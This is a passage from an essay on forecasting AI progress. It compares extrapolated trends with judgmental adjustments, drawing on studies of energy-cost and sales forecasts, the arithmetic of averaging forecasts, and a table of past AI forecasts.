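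Even a ratio of 33 is too large to ignore. METR itself has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. If the gap between tests and real work is constant, an extrapolated growth rate could still be right. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but forecasters who beat the superforecasters on benchmarks haven't yet shown that their trends predict useful work.

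### Energy costs and sales forecasts

The closest precedent for chip prices is the cost of energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' past forecasts with forecasts from simple models that extended cost trends over time or tied costs to cumulative production. For six technologies, it also compares both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

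The models did better overall, but both models and experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes across the energy sector were the likely cause. In forecasts for ten technologies in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

This supports using the fitted trend as the starting point for a quantity like price-performance. It also shows that six technologies can count as far fewer than six independent tests when one change affects them all, a problem the AI forecasts share.

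Studies of business forecasting have much larger samples, and their results are more favourable to judgment. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, gathered more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. At each company, software forecast demand for a product, and staff then adjusted the forecast. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

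Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were biased towards optimism.

A plausible reason is that staff make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a number looks slightly off. In the running example, that would mean keeping 0.14 unless the forecaster has a reason strong enough to change it a lot, since a small change based on a vague feeling, such as lowering it to 0.13, is the kind of adjustment that did badly.

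The finding about direction carries over less easily to AI forecasts. Cotra roughly halved the fitted rate of algorithmic progress, a large downward adjustment that moved the input further from later estimates. Staff who adjust sales forecasts make thousands of similar decisions and see the results soon afterwards, but a forecaster who adjusts an AI trend downward for the next thirty years gets no such feedback. The optimistic bias in sales forecasts also comes from working for the company, and many AI forecasters have no product to sell.

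*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested the simplest blend, the average of a model's forecast and a manager's. In five business forecasting situations, a combination always did better than either source alone. Its R², the share of variation that a forecast explains, averaged 0.09, or 16%, higher than the better source's, which implies that the better source alone explained a little over half of the variation.

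A short calculation shows when an equal average should win. Let the better source have errors with standard deviation s and the worse one r·s, with correlation ρ between them. If neither is biased, the average has a smaller expected squared error than the better source whenever

r² + 2ρr < 3

If two sources' errors are independent, their simple average beats the better source alone as long as the worse source's errors are less than 1.73 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit falls to 1.30, and at 0.8 to 1.11. The chip expert's margin of 0.03 is 1.5 times the trend's 0.02, so averaging 0.14 and 0.10 to get 0.12 beats the trend alone only if the correlation is below 0.25. Managers in Blattberg and Hoch's study knew things about their products that the models' data left out. If a chip expert has mostly read the same price charts, the correlation is less likely to be below 0.25.

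Averaging also can't remove an error that both sources share. If the trend and the expert both underestimate the pace of change, as in most of the energy forecasts, their average will too.

### What one fast period can show

In the AI forecasts, using judgment to slow a trend looks like a mistake. The next table lists cases where both the trend and the judgment were on record. The 3.5 years in the first row is within the range Cotra gave for the recent trend. The 3.0 years in the second row is converted from one tournament team's figure of a tenfold improvement per decade.

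| Forecast | Trend | After judgment | Later figure | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020, halving time of computing prices | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | Judgment |
| Superforecasters 2022, the same | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | Trend |
| Cotra 2020, algorithmic halving time | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 0.6 years | Trend |
| Superforecasters 2022, the same | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | Trend |
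| Cotra 2026, time horizon | just under 20 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours | Judgment |

In every row, the number that implied faster progress was closer to the outcome, so judgment beat the trend only when it predicted faster progress than the trend did. That would happen in any period when progress was faster than the fitted trends, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so the table is weak evidence on whether arguments for a slowdown are usually bad.

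The period may have been unusual because AI was speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's investigation that Anthropic has already met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. If that is correct, some of the 2026 outcomes reflect a change that trends fitted in 2020 or 2022 could not have included. In that case, plain extrapolation beat the assumed slowdowns partly by luck, because it also left out the acceleration.

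Outcomes that share a cause also provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI results in the tournament. If the results were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. But all four depend on how fast language models improve. With the strongest possible dependence, the chance of all four is the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The experts' probabilities give 1 in 500 with independence and 1 in 12 with the strongest dependence. The superforecasters were probably wrong about AI and not just unlucky, but the evidence for this is far weaker than four independent misses would be.

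The same arithmetic applies to a general rule about slowing trends. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that slowing a trend makes forecasts worse 80% of the time and that it does so 50% of the time. If slowing the trend makes the forecast worse in ten cases in a row, and the cases are independent, the probability of the 80% view rises to 99%. If the results have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, the ten cases provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and the probability rises only to about 66%.

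In other cases, forecasts of slower progress were more accurate. OpenAI reported in 2018 how fast training compute was growing, and people who expected that growth to slow were right. The tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic. In Meng and colleagues' study of energy costs, the forecasts of faster change were again more accurate, but they covered a decade when governments were pushing hard for cheaper technology.

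The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and again includes hydrogen costs and carbon capture, along with AI milestones and American spending on computing research. The AI answers will probably still move together. A better test of slowdowns would compare inputs that can move separately, such as chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, and include some years in which AI progress fell behind its trend.
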